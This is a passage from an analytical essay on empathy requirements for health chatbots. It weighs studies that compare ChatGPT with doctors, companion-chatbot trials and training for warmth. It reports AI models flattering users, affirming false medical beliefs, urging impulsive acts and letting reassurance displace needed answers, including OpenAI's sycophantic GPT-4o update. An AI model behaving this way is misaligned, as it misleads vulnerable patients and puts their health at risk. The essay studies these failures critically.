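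Of the studies that favoured ChatGPT, the smallest lead was in one where 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis scored answers from neurologists and from ChatGPT-3.5. They used the CARE measure, an empathy questionnaire with a scale from 10 to 50. ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher, a standardised difference of 0.15, which means its answer would score higher than a neurologist's about 54 per cent of the time. The lead may be small because these neurologists wrote kinder answers than the doctors in other studies, rather than because of the questionnaire.

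Results also depended on who was rating. In a study of questions about lupus, patients who read the replies in English rated ChatGPT's 1.32 points higher than the rheumatologists' on an 11-point scale, while specialist raters saw almost no difference. For the Chinese replies, specialists saw a larger gap than patients did.

Reply length may explain some of ChatGPT's lead. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the doctors' 52 in a well-known study of questions from a public forum. Clinicians judged 45 per cent of the chatbot's answers to be empathic, but under 5 per cent of the doctors'. In a study of breast reconstruction that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT's full replies scored higher than the human ones, but its brief replies did not score significantly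 higher. A doctor who writes 200 words to a stranger shows some concern by making the effort. Longer replies take ChatGPT no comparable effort, so raters who reward length may be giving it credit for a sacrifice it didn't make.

Richter and colleagues pooled four studies and found an even larger lead for AI, 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60). At least three of the four are also in Howcroft's review, so this is hardly independent confirmation. None of the ten studies in Richter's review was a randomised trial, and all looked at single exchanges.

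Two of the ten studies bear more directly on what a patient gains. In one, gastroenterologists and ChatGPT scored almost the same for empathy on questions about inflammatory bowel disease (3.95 and 3.98 out of 5), but ChatGPT did worse on excerpts from back-and-forth consultations. In the other, GPT-4 rewrote pathology reports in simpler language. Patients' comprehension scores rose from 5.2 to 8.0 out of 10, and the time needed to explain a report fell from 35 minutes to 10. The benefit came from clarity, which is close to what the woman with the biopsy report wanted on Friday evening.

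Howcroft and colleagues infer that text chatbots are unlikely to harm patients through a lack of empathy. That is reasonable if the harm comes from curt wording, but Howick points out that none of the studies measured harm, such as the chatbot missing a warning sign. Patients may not notice such a failure. In a German study that Richter and colleagues describe, doctors considered a few of ChatGPT's answers potentially harmful, though fewer than they did for the human experts, and patients could not tell which ones they were.

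The chatbots in these comparisons date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may well write better replies, which would increase $x$ but leave $b$ as uncertain as before.

### From ratings to health

Comparing two versions of one chatbot is more relevant to step 3 than comparing a chatbot with a doctor. In *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health*, Qin, Nan and colleagues reviewed 31 experiments on health chatbots with added social skills. Empathic replies were the most common addition, in 18 studies, and others included small talk, jokes and stories about the chatbot's own supposed experiences. Qin and colleagues could pool 25 experiments, with 4,525 participants, that compared such a chatbot with a plainer one. They used Hedges' $g$, a version of $d$ that corrects for small samples.

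| Outcome | Effect of added social skills (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Users' opinion of the chatbot | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.66 |
| Psychological outcomes, such as mood and stress | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |
| Use of the chatbot, or intention to use it | 0.11 | −0.05 to 0.26 |
| Health outcomes | 0.18 | −0.13 to 0.50 |

The estimate for health equals the 0.18 that Howick and colleagues found for empathic consultations with clinicians, but it comes from three studies. Leaving out one of them raises it to 0.44, and leaving out another reduces it to zero. Only five of the 31 experiments measured an outcome that Qin and colleagues counted as health, and those outcomes were mostly intentions, such as planning to cook a recommended recipe or get a vaccination. With so little evidence, the confidence interval includes both a slight harm and a benefit larger than any that the pooled clinician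 trials found.

The psychological result is better evidence for step 3. If a kinder reply leaves the woman less frightened until Monday, she has gained something even if her tumour is unaffected. But some of these outcomes are very close to what the researchers changed, such as whether people felt supported after reading supportive words. The effect was smaller in later studies, by 0.26 for each year of publication, perhaps because a sympathetic chatbot was no longer a novelty. All the studies of psychological outcomes appeared within a few years of one another, so this trend may not last. Qin and colleagues judged only one of the 25 experiments to be at low risk of bias, and their search ended in December 2023, before most people had much experience of chatbots built on large language models.

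Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, varied only the empathy of a newer kind of chatbot. They built three WhatsApp coaches on the same model, GPT-4o, to help inactive people exercise more. One had instructions not to be empathic. Another showed GPT-4o's default empathy. The most empathic coach looked for openings for empathy, such as self-criticism, and responded in ways that researchers had recorded among health professionals. Each participant used all three coaches, switching weekly for six weeks.

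Participants reported about 4,740 steps a day with the unempathic coach, 5,220 with the default one and 4,880 with the most empathic one. Chance could easily produce differences of this size. Many participants did not notice that the coaches differed in empathy, and they rated the unempathic one slightly more useful. However, their intention to follow the advice and their confidence that they could follow it both improved faster with the most empathic coach, each by 0.011 points a day on a five-point scale compared with the unempathic one. If sustained for six weeks, that would add up to almost half a point. Li and colleagues think empathy may work without users noticing it, as a friendly tone of voice can. But average intention was lowest with the most empathic coach, and the study tested so many outcomes that one or two would probably look significant by chance.

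The sample is too small to decide between these readings. Thirty-three people enrolled, but the analysis covers 13, of whom ten were women and most were in their twenties. They were inactive people who wanted to exercise more, not patients, and they reported their own step counts. Of the 18 who did not finish, nine had last talked to the unempathic coach and three to the most empathic one. Li and colleagues count this as evidence in favour of empathy, but a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in four even if the version of the coach made no difference.

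Step counts rose over the six weeks whichever coach people used. Participants said this was because the coach kept asking, which is plausible. One felt pressure to do something because the coach would ask again. A coach can give such reminders without empathy. The study had no group without a coach, however, so the rise may have had other causes.

Halpern expects patients to be more open with attuned doctors, and researchers can test whether the same is true with AI without waiting for health outcomes. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Health Inquiry with AI*, studied conversations between 48 people in China and a health chatbot that sometimes used empathic wording. With that wording, people typed five or six more characters per message, but they were not significantly more likely to ask questions, express worries or volunteer details. The topic had more influence, with people asking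 more questions about embarrassing symptoms and volunteering more about mental health. The participants were acting out written scenarios, so they had no secrets of their own to hold back, and a study of this size could miss a moderate effect.

### What a clinician brings besides the words

Suppose a nurse from the clinic calls the woman on Friday evening and says exactly what the chatbot wrote. The woman may still get more from the call than from the chatbot's message, for reasons that ratings of text cannot capture.

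She and the nurse may share a history. A nurse who remembers that the woman's sister died of cancer knows without being told why the report is so frightening. In only two of Howcroft's 15 studies did clinicians reply to their own patients with access to their records. ChatGPT led by 0.48 in one and dermatologists led by 0.99 in the other, both less favourable to AI than the average. Two studies are too few to establish a pattern, and outside raters might miss what a remark means to someone who has known her doctor for years. Software can also keep a record of past conversations. One of Li's participants thought the coach was genuine because it remembered what she had told it. Another told the coach that an ankle injury had healed, but it kept treating the ankle as an obstacle.

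The nurse is also spending some of her limited attention on this patient, which for Perry is what gives empathy its value. Researchers can test part of Perry's claim by telling people who wrote a reply. Let $W$ be how much better people rate the AI's wording than a human's, and let $L$ be how much they mark a reply down on learning that it came from software. When everyone knows who wrote what, the AI's lead is

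$$\text{lead} = W - L$$

Nearly all the studies in Howcroft's review hid the source from the raters, so they measured $W$, the gain in ratings from the AI's wording. Perry's group found that people preferred identical replies when they were labelled as human. Because the wording was the same, that preference reflects only $L$, the loss in ratings from knowing that an AI was involved. Howcroft and colleagues also cite Perry on chats in which people sought emotional support online. Replies written with AI's help scored higher than purely human ones, but the advantage disappeared when users learned of the AI's part, so $W$ and $L$ were about equal. Richter and colleagues, however, describe four experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, with 556 participants in all, in which $W$ was larger than $L$. People rated AI messages as more compassionate than those of expert counsellors even when they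 knew which were which.

These findings are compatible, because the penalty for the AI label could be the same in each case while the quality of the human replies varied. A hospital that tells patients they are talking to a chatbot gets $W - L$, so the chatbot's large lead in blind comparisons overstates what those patients would feel. None of these experiments shows how the label affects health, and a patient who says a chatbot's sympathy counts for less might still sleep better after reading it.

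Because the nurse can also act, her sympathy gives the woman reason to think help may be coming. This difference depends partly on what the hospital allows its software to do. A curt chatbot with access to the appointment system might help the woman more than a warm one without it, and if so, empathy is not what the software lacks. Some of the other things Howick lists would be harder to replace with software, such as holding a child's hand during a painful procedure or noticing from a teenager's posture that he is too embarrassed to say what is wrong.

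Finally, patient and nurse have obligations to each other. Someone who has promised a nurse to take his tablets may take them partly to avoid letting her down, and she is supposed to notice if he stops. Software can create some of this feeling in the user. One of Li's participants hesitated to criticise the coach in case it got angry, and another became more active because it felt as if someone was watching. The feeling may help people exercise, but the software has no obligation in return, and the chatbot in the woman's browser, for example, would not detect whether she went to her appointment on Monday.

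Any of these could be a supporting factor in Cartwright's sense, but nobody knows which of them matter.

### A month with chatbots that seek a relationship

Developers could try to supply the missing relationship by making the chatbot behave more like a friend. Two randomised trials tested the effects of talking to such systems for weeks.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships. Within the chatbot group, people who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with family and friends. This within-group pattern is a correlation,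 and the trial cannot isolate empathy because it compared a chatbot with no chatbot. Still, the pattern suggests that effects could differ greatly between people who treat software as a companion and people who don't, which an average would not show.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied the chatbot's behaviour itself, with 3,534 British adults across two trials. They studied relationship-seeking AI, which acts as if it wants a personal bond with the user. It jokes, expresses emotions, talks about experiences it claims to have had, and gradually reveals more about itself.

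To control how strongly a model did this, they used a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the researchers trained a vector $v$ that pushes those numbers towards relationship-seeking replies. While the model is writing, the software changes its internal state $h$ to

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Llama-3.1-70B behaves as usual when the setting $\lambda$ is 0, is most relationship-seeking at $\lambda = 1$, and is cold and formal at $\lambda = -1$. The researchers could therefore assign people different levels, like doses in a drug trial, and users could not easily undo the setting by asking the model to change its manner.

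In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model had access to their earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered the final questions a month later. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the cold ones in the main trial. Points are on scales from 0 to 100.

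| Outcome | Difference due to relationship-seeking | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 points | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) | Little change |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points | Rose, and faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 points | Fell, and faster with relationship-seeking AI |
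| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points | Measured before and after only |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) | Measured before and after only |
| Social health | 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) | Measured before and after only |

The AI's appeal faded while attachment to it grew. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect the end of a routine. When the study ended, 44 per cent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. Kirk and colleagues also followed individuals and found that about 23 per cent came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they regard as an early sign of dependence. Relationship-seeking AI added about one such person for every 23 exposed to it, or one for every 11 when the conversations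 were also about personal matters. The effects were strongest at a moderate dose, $\lambda = 0.5$. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to about 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already part of the way to that dose.

Four weeks of conversations with AI brought no discernible psychosocial benefit. People felt a little better immediately after talking to relationship-seeking AI, but this effect shrank over the month. The study was large enough that the confidence interval for emotional health excludes any benefit above 0.05 of a standard deviation, less than half the 0.11 in Kelley's trials of clinicians. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the personal conversations did no harm but lacked a benefit that the policy conversations had. That interpretation depends on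 comparing the two trials, and people were not randomly assigned between them.

Memory also had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health, although they noticed when the model remembered them. A record of earlier chats captures only a little of the history that a patient shares with a nurse, so this result is evidence against only the simplest way of imitating that history.

Relationship-seeking AI produced a ten-point increase in people's sense of being understood, but their health did not change. This casts some doubt on the idea that kind replies improve health by making patients feel understood. Perhaps the feeling improves health only if it comes from a person or leads to some action.

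But relationship-seeking differs from empathy. A good nurse can acknowledge a patient's fear without joking or describing an illness of her own, and many patients would prefer that she did neither. Kirk's vector changed all of these behaviours together, so the attachment may have come from the claims of friendship rather than from any understanding in the replies. A chatbot that only recognised what users felt might create less attachment and do more good. The participants were also a cross-section of adults rather than patients. They talked to an AI because researchers asked them to, and most had less distress to relieve than someone who has just read "carcinoma" in her biopsy report.

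### A trial that would settle the question

To test step 3 directly, researchers would give patients the same model and medical advice, vary only the empathy, and measure the patients' health. They might recruit people with diabetes, whose blood sugar a laboratory can check, or people waiting to discuss an abnormal test result.

The model would first write the medical content. It would then add either empathic sentences or neutral ones of the same length, because length alone can raise empathy scores. Clinicians would compare the advice in samples from both versions, since making a model warmer can change what it advises. All patients would know they were dealing with software, as they would in ordinary use. Partway through, they would fill in the CARE measure themselves. If they could not tell the versions apart, like many of Li's participants, the trial would provide little evidence about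 the effect of noticeable empathy.

Follow-up should last several months because blood sugar control changes slowly and the appeal of Kirk's friendlier models faded within four weeks. Researchers would record blood sugar, anxiety, delays in seeking urgent care, and whether people kept appointments and took their medicine.

The trial would need many more people than Li's. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of size $d$ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

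$$n = \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

patients. That is about 485 per group for an effect of 0.18, and about 1,300 for an effect of 0.11. Kirk's main trial was not much smaller than the second of these would be. A chatbot trial also avoids one weakness of the clinician studies, where a few unusually likeable doctors could sway the result. But a trial of one model resembles a trial of one doctor, so researchers would have to repeat it with other models before a legislature could apply the result to all of them.

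Such a trial would show whether empathic wording from software helps, but not whether the same wording helps more when it comes from a person. To test that, researchers could add two groups whose messages come from a named nurse who has read the patient's notes and who checks and sends each message.

| Sender | Neutral wording | Empathic wording |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | A | B |
| Nurse | C | D |

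If the letters stand for each group's average health, B − A is the benefit of the chatbot's empathy and D − C is the benefit of the nurse's. If step 3 is right, these will be about equal. A difference between them would measure how much the benefit of empathy depends on its coming from a person. Detecting a gap of 0.11 between the two benefits would take about 10,400 patients in all. C − A measures what a nurse adds when her wording is no warmer than the chatbot's.

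If B − A were close to zero but patients still rated the empathic chatbot higher, health benefits could not justify an expression requirement. Its defenders would have to argue that comfort or courtesy is worth requiring for its own sake. If C − A were large, the hospital would do more for the woman's health by having a nurse talk to her by phone on Friday evening than by rewriting the chatbot's replies.

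## What changes when one system speaks to millions

A nurse who phones patients may be so reassuring that some of them put off seeing a doctor. This puts only her own patients at risk, and the nurse on the next shift may not be reassuring enough. A company, by contrast, sets one default manner for all of its chatbot's users. OpenAI's 2025 statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that one default could not suit them all.

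### Shared and independent errors

Suppose each clinician's manner raises or lowers the share of her patients who leave with a wrong idea, compared with the average clinician. Call the standard deviation of these errors $s$ and the correlation between any two clinicians' errors $\rho$. If $n$ clinicians have equally many patients, the variance of their average error is

$$\text{Var} = s^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

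If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is zero and the variance shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. If every clinician makes the same error, $\rho$ is 1 and the variance stays at $s^2$ for any $n$. With $s$ at 5 percentage points and 10,000 clinicians, the average error is typically 0.05 points from zero when errors are independent and 5 points from zero when they are fully shared.

Real doctors fall somewhere in between, because they learn from the same textbooks and guidelines. Even with $\rho$ at 0.1, the typical average error is 1.6 points, and adding more doctors barely reduces it. For chatbots, $\rho$ is also below 1, because several companies make them and users can ask for a different tone. But an expression requirement could raise $\rho$, because competing chatbots might acquire the same faults if every company trained its models to pass the same empathy test.

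The formula describes the spread of possible outcomes, not the average. One chatbot could easily be better than the average doctor. The spread still matters to patients, because someone with an over-reassuring doctor can get a second opinion, but asking the same chatbot again is a poor substitute for one.

### What happened when researchers trained models to be warm

An empathic manner shared across millions of conversations would be harmless if it didn't change the content of the advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether it does in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. This warmth training aims to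 make a model's replies friendlier and more empathic in style.

The researchers asked the original and warm models questions with checkable answers, including medical exam questions reworded as a user might ask them ("My brother, a 15-year-old…"). They sometimes added a mistaken guess at the answer or a sentence about the user's feelings. The table shows the models' average increase in errors after warmth training.

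| Question | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All four sets of questions, nothing added | 7.4 |
| Medical exam questions, nothing added | 8.6 |
| User expresses admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states a false belief | 11.0 |
| User states a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a rise in error rates of 10 to 30 points, and the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* repeats that range. The average rise on plain questions was 7.4 points, so the larger increases must come from particular models and kinds of question. That average is still large, because the original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent depending on the task. Warm models were also about 40 per cent more likely to affirm a user's false belief. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language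 models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), most models reject the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm one called it "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

This matters most for users like the woman with the biopsy report, who is upset and may well write that she thinks it's probably benign. But the researchers tested sadness, anger and happiness, not fear, and only sadness widened the gap significantly.

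Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Depending on the model and the question, the cold versions had error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models. Warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the 7.4-point difference to 7.0. Instructing models to be warm, without training them, had smaller and less consistent effects.

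In the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), warmth means much more than acknowledging someone's fear. The rewriting instructions include empathy and validation of feelings, but also an informal style, as if to "a trusted friend", and the use of "we" to create closeness. The study doesn't show which of these made the models less reliable. A sentence such as "this must be frightening to read alone" might not reduce accuracy at all.

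The models are also old. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Ibrahim and her co-authors acknowledge that companies with large training budgets may use better methods than imitating rewritten replies, but they expect many makers of companion and counselling apps to keep using simple methods like theirs.

### Whether a model can be both warm and accurate

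*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) challenges these findings most directly. It argues that the earlier study lacked the right control, a model trained on the same conversations with the replies left in their original tone. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues trained three small models this way and compared them with warm versions. They also trained warm models on a smaller set of questions resembling the tests. The table shows the percentage of medical exam questions each version answered correctly.

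| Model | Before training | Original tone | Warm | Warm, trained on questions like the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59 | 57 | 56 | 59 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66 | 63 | 62 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68 | 58 | 59 | 66 |

Training on general conversations lowered the scores, but warm replies lowered them about as much as ordinary ones. Scores barely fell for warm models trained on suitable questions. With 500 questions, chance could easily produce differences of two or three points.

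This conflicts with the results for the cold models, which mostly kept their accuracy after training on general conversations. The difference may be due to model size, with small models losing accuracy whatever the tone and larger ones losing it mainly when the tone is warm. Shi and colleagues trained models with about 8 billion parameters on nearly ten times as many conversations, whereas the cold models were much larger. The only model of that size in the earlier study, Llama-8b, had no cold version, and it was the only one whose general knowledge clearly declined after warmth training.

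Shi and colleagues' title also overstates their results. On a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, the warm models trained on suitable questions scored 23, 9 and 13 points lower than the originals. Models trained to vary their tone by subject (professional for medicine, warm for emotional support) did better: two lost 8 and 6 points, and the third gained 20. When the researchers directly rewarded one model for empathy, its factual recall and honesty got worse, though they ran that experiment only once.

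A reply can also fail by being accurate and kind but leaving out the practical answer. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) tested for this with 130 scenarios, each containing a practical obstacle that a good answer must mention. Half came from users in distress. Raters mentally deleted the supportive sentences from each reply and judged whether a useful answer remained. Across 18 models, reassurance displaced the answer in 0 to 38 per cent of these scenarios, and stronger models generally did better. In one family of models, the failure rate for distressed users fell from 52 to 14 per cent after direct preference optimisation, a training stage that uses pairs of replies with one marked as better. Ariel and Laban wrote the scenarios and did most of the scoring themselves, although outside raters largely agreed with them on a sample.

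A model can comfort someone and still give the needed information, but it seems harder to keep the warmth while removing the sycophancy. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried this with steering vectors, the technique that Kirk and colleagues used to control relationship-seeking. The vectors for warmth and sycophancy point in similar directions, so subtracting one also removes some of the other. Before steering, Llama 2 7B chose the sycophantic answer 85 per cent of the time and the warm answer 61.5 per cent. The standard method reduced sycophancy to 51.5 per cent but also reduced warmth to 30. A method that separates the two vectors reduced sycophancy by the same amount and left warmth at 43. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the two traits may overlap less in newer models.

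Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports a similar tension in its products. It tested whether the models could change course in conversations that might already have become sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 10 per cent of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37 per cent. The company attributes these results to a trade-off with warmth, since it had trained Haiku to push back more, sometimes more than users would like. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) later reported that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in tests on relationship advice, after training aimed at that problem. The company does not claim that this training caused the whole improvement. It also measured sycophancy rather than warmth, so Opus 4.7 may also be less warm.

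Together, these studies make it doubtful that warmth reduces accuracy by a fixed amount. But they suggest that developers who pursue warmth without checking for errors are likely to get more errors.

### One change of tone for every user

OpenAI made such a mistake on 24 and 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

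OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up, which can favour agreement. The company thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update passed OpenAI's automated pre-release tests, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

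ChatGPT then served as many people each week as 250,000 family doctors would if each had 2,000 patients. No professional body has to plan for that many doctors starting to flatter their patients on the same weekend. OpenAI's account doesn't include how many people acted on bad advice, so the episode shows how far a fault in tone can spread, but not how much harm it does.

The update also shows how a regulator's test for empathy could go wrong, because the updated chatbot would probably have scored well on a questionnaire about whether it was supportive.

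### The case for scale

Defenders of empathy requirements can argue that scale also supports their case, since public health often depends on benefits too small for any one person to notice. A company can change a chatbot's manner for 10 million people in a day. The pooled effect from trials of clinicians, d = 0.11, would mean about 4 more patients in every 100 doing well, or roughly 400,000 of those 10 million.

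A company can also correct it in a day. OpenAI released, diagnosed and withdrew its update in less than a week, while American hospitals' patient ratings took years to improve. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after complaints that it was too formal. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the change was due to reach users worldwide within one day. OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*.

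Shared faults are easier to find, too. Anthropic used software to analyse a sample of a million conversations and found that Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of those where people sought personal guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships. Nobody could check a million medical consultations this way, and a hospital that discovers one doctor's bad habit still has to check the next doctor separately.

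This is a good argument for using a single system, provided somebody measures the right thing. OpenAI noticed flattery quickly because it was visible in the chats. If the woman stays home on Monday because a chatbot reassured her, the chat won't show it. Frequent updates also make slow harms hard to trace. OpenAI's release notes list five changes to the tone or style of ChatGPT's "Instant" models between January and May 2026, so a trial that followed patients for several months could end after the version it tested was gone.

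### An illustration with 10 million conversations

The following numbers are invented to show how the benefits and harms combine. Suppose 10 million people each have one conversation about their health with a chatbot that a new rule has made more empathic. Let $g$ be the share who do better because of the empathy, $r$ the rise in the error rate, $p$ the share of those extra errors that harm someone, and $H$ how bad one harm is compared with how good one benefit is. Counting in units of one benefit, the net effect is

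$$\text{Net} = 10{,}000{,}000 \times (g - r\,p\,H)$$

A 10-percentage-point rise in the error rate means a million more wrong answers. Most would do no harm, because the user ignores the answer, the mistake is trivial, or a doctor corrects it.

| People helped ($g$) | Rise in errors ($r$) | Errors that harm ($p$) | Severity ($H$) | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10 points | 1% | 10 | +300,000 |
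| 4% | 10 points | 1% | 100 | −600,000 |
| 4% | 10 points | 5% | 10 | −100,000 |
| 0% | 10 points | 1% | 10 | −100,000 |
| 4% | 1 point | 1% | 100 | +300,000 |

A large population multiplies a small benefit and a small harm by the same amount. It doesn't change whether the overall effect is good or bad, so the number of people reached can't alone favour an empathy requirement.

The sign depends on four numbers, and researchers don't have a good estimate of any of them. The 4 per cent comes from clinicians, and for chatbots the benefit to health could be zero. The 10-point rise is somewhat above Ibrahim's average for plain questions, and Shi and colleagues' results suggest that careful training might bring it close to zero. Researchers know almost nothing about $p$ and $H$, which must vary with the question. A mistake about the meaning of "carcinoma" may last only until Monday's appointment,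 but one about whether chest pain can wait could kill someone.

Shared error makes this ignorance more dangerous. Suppose $g$ is 4 per cent, $p$ is 1 per cent and $H$ is 40, and that greater empathy is equally likely to raise errors by 0 or by 20 points. The expected net effect is zero. If 10,000 doctors with 1,000 patients each became more empathic, and any rise in errors was independent from doctor to doctor, the gains and losses would usually cancel to within about 8,000 of zero. A single chatbot serving the same 10 million patients would produce either a gain or a loss of 400,000.

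A company could find out which by first giving the warmer version to a small share of users and checking the accuracy of its advice. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small group, but looked at whether those users liked it.

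## Who answers for a clinician's empathy and who for an AI's

OpenAI decided for itself when to release the flattering version of GPT-4o and when to withdraw it. A doctor who flattered patients into bad decisions might have to answer to a licensing board and a court. Clinicians in the trials of empathic consultations were accountable in this way, and that accountability may be one of the supporting factors empathy needs to help patients.

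### What stands behind a clinician's concern

A doctor needs a licence to practise, so a board that revokes it takes away her occupation. No chatbot holds a licence in any health profession in Pennsylvania, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Report Unlicensed Practice by a Chatbot*, so a board has none to revoke. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, its maker can lose customers or a lawsuit but can still sell the chatbot for other work, such as help with spreadsheets.

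Patients can also sue a doctor whose carelessness harms them. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* argues that mental health professionals who gave the kind of advice some chatbots give would probably breach their duty to the patient and expose themselves to malpractice suits.

Clinicians must put the patient's interests ahead of their own and keep what she tells them confidential. In *Regulating AI in Mental Health*, Tavory (2024) contrasts them with companies that run mental health bots for profit and have no duty of care to balance the profit motive. These companies typically ask users to accept a privacy policy, which often lets them pass users' data to third parties, whereas a therapist would not ask a patient to agree to the commercial use of her secrets.

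A clinician who stops treating someone generally has to give them notice and time to find other care. Tavory quotes a WhatsApp message in which a support bot told a user called Rachel that it had been "a true privilege" to support her, but that from 18 May it would do so only through the premium version. The bot apologised and acknowledged that the change might affect her, so the message might well score highly for expressed empathy.

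In Cartwright's equation, these duties are part of $b(u)$, the factors that determine how much empathy helps a patient. Clinicians in both arms of a trial normally have these duties. The acupuncturist who barely spoke was as accountable as the one who listened for 45 minutes, so comparing the two can't show how warmth would affect patients without accountability.

A doctor's duties could matter in two ways. A patient may tell a doctor more because the doctor must keep it private, and the doctor must then act sensibly on it. Or the patient may be comforted because the doctor has something to lose by being insincere. Comfort doesn't seem to depend entirely on these duties, since the chatbots in Qin's review improved mood and reduced stress without them. Benefits that require someone to follow up seem more likely to depend on them.

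The trial sketched earlier, in which a nurse and a chatbot each send plain or empathic messages, would not isolate the effect of accountability, because the nurse differs from the chatbot in being both human and accountable. Researchers could add chatbot groups in which a named clinic takes responsibility for the advice and promises to phone if an answer is alarming. If empathic wording helped more in those groups than in the ordinary chatbot groups, accountability would be part of the explanation.

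### "I'm worried about this symptom"

Suppose on Saturday the woman with the biopsy report develops a fever, and the skin around the biopsy site turns red. She describes this to a doctor, who says, "I'm worried about this symptom." Saying so commits the doctor to follow up, normally by recording the concern, examining the woman or sending her to someone who can, and telling her what to do if the redness spreads. If the doctor records her worry but does nothing else, and the infection gets worse, the note becomes evidence against her.

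A chatbot can write the same sentence and advise the woman to go to urgent care, which may be the right advice. But if she closes the browser, her clinic never learns of the fever, and nobody has to find out whether she went. It is also legally unclear who the "I" in the chatbot's sentence is. Wills, in *Care for Chatbots*, examines negligence law in England and Canada and finds it hard to identify who makes a representation when a language model generates a statement. A further hurdle is whether that person can owe the user a duty of care.

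The sentence also gives the woman information, and how much depends on how readily the speaker uses it. Suppose one in ten symptoms like hers is serious. If a speaker expresses worry about a share $h$ of the serious ones and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then the chance that hers is serious, once she has heard the sentence, is

$$P = \frac{0.1\,h}{0.1\,h + 0.9\,f}$$

The numbers below are invented.

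| Speaker | Worried when serious ($h$) | Worried when harmless ($f$) | Chance it is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful doctor | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Cautious chatbot | 80% | 40% | 18% |
| Chatbot trained to sound concerned | 95% | 80% | 12% |

The third speaker catches more serious cases than the others, but when it expresses worry, the chance that a case is serious rises only from 10 to 12 per cent, so the woman learns almost nothing from it. An expression requirement could push chatbots to behave like this speaker if the test rewarded concern regardless of the symptom.

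A regulator could keep $h$ high and $f$ low without relying on accountability, by measuring both rates directly, and a well-tested chatbot might do better than a tired doctor. Liability can also distort these rates, because a doctor who fears a lawsuit may express worry and order tests for symptoms she thinks are harmless.

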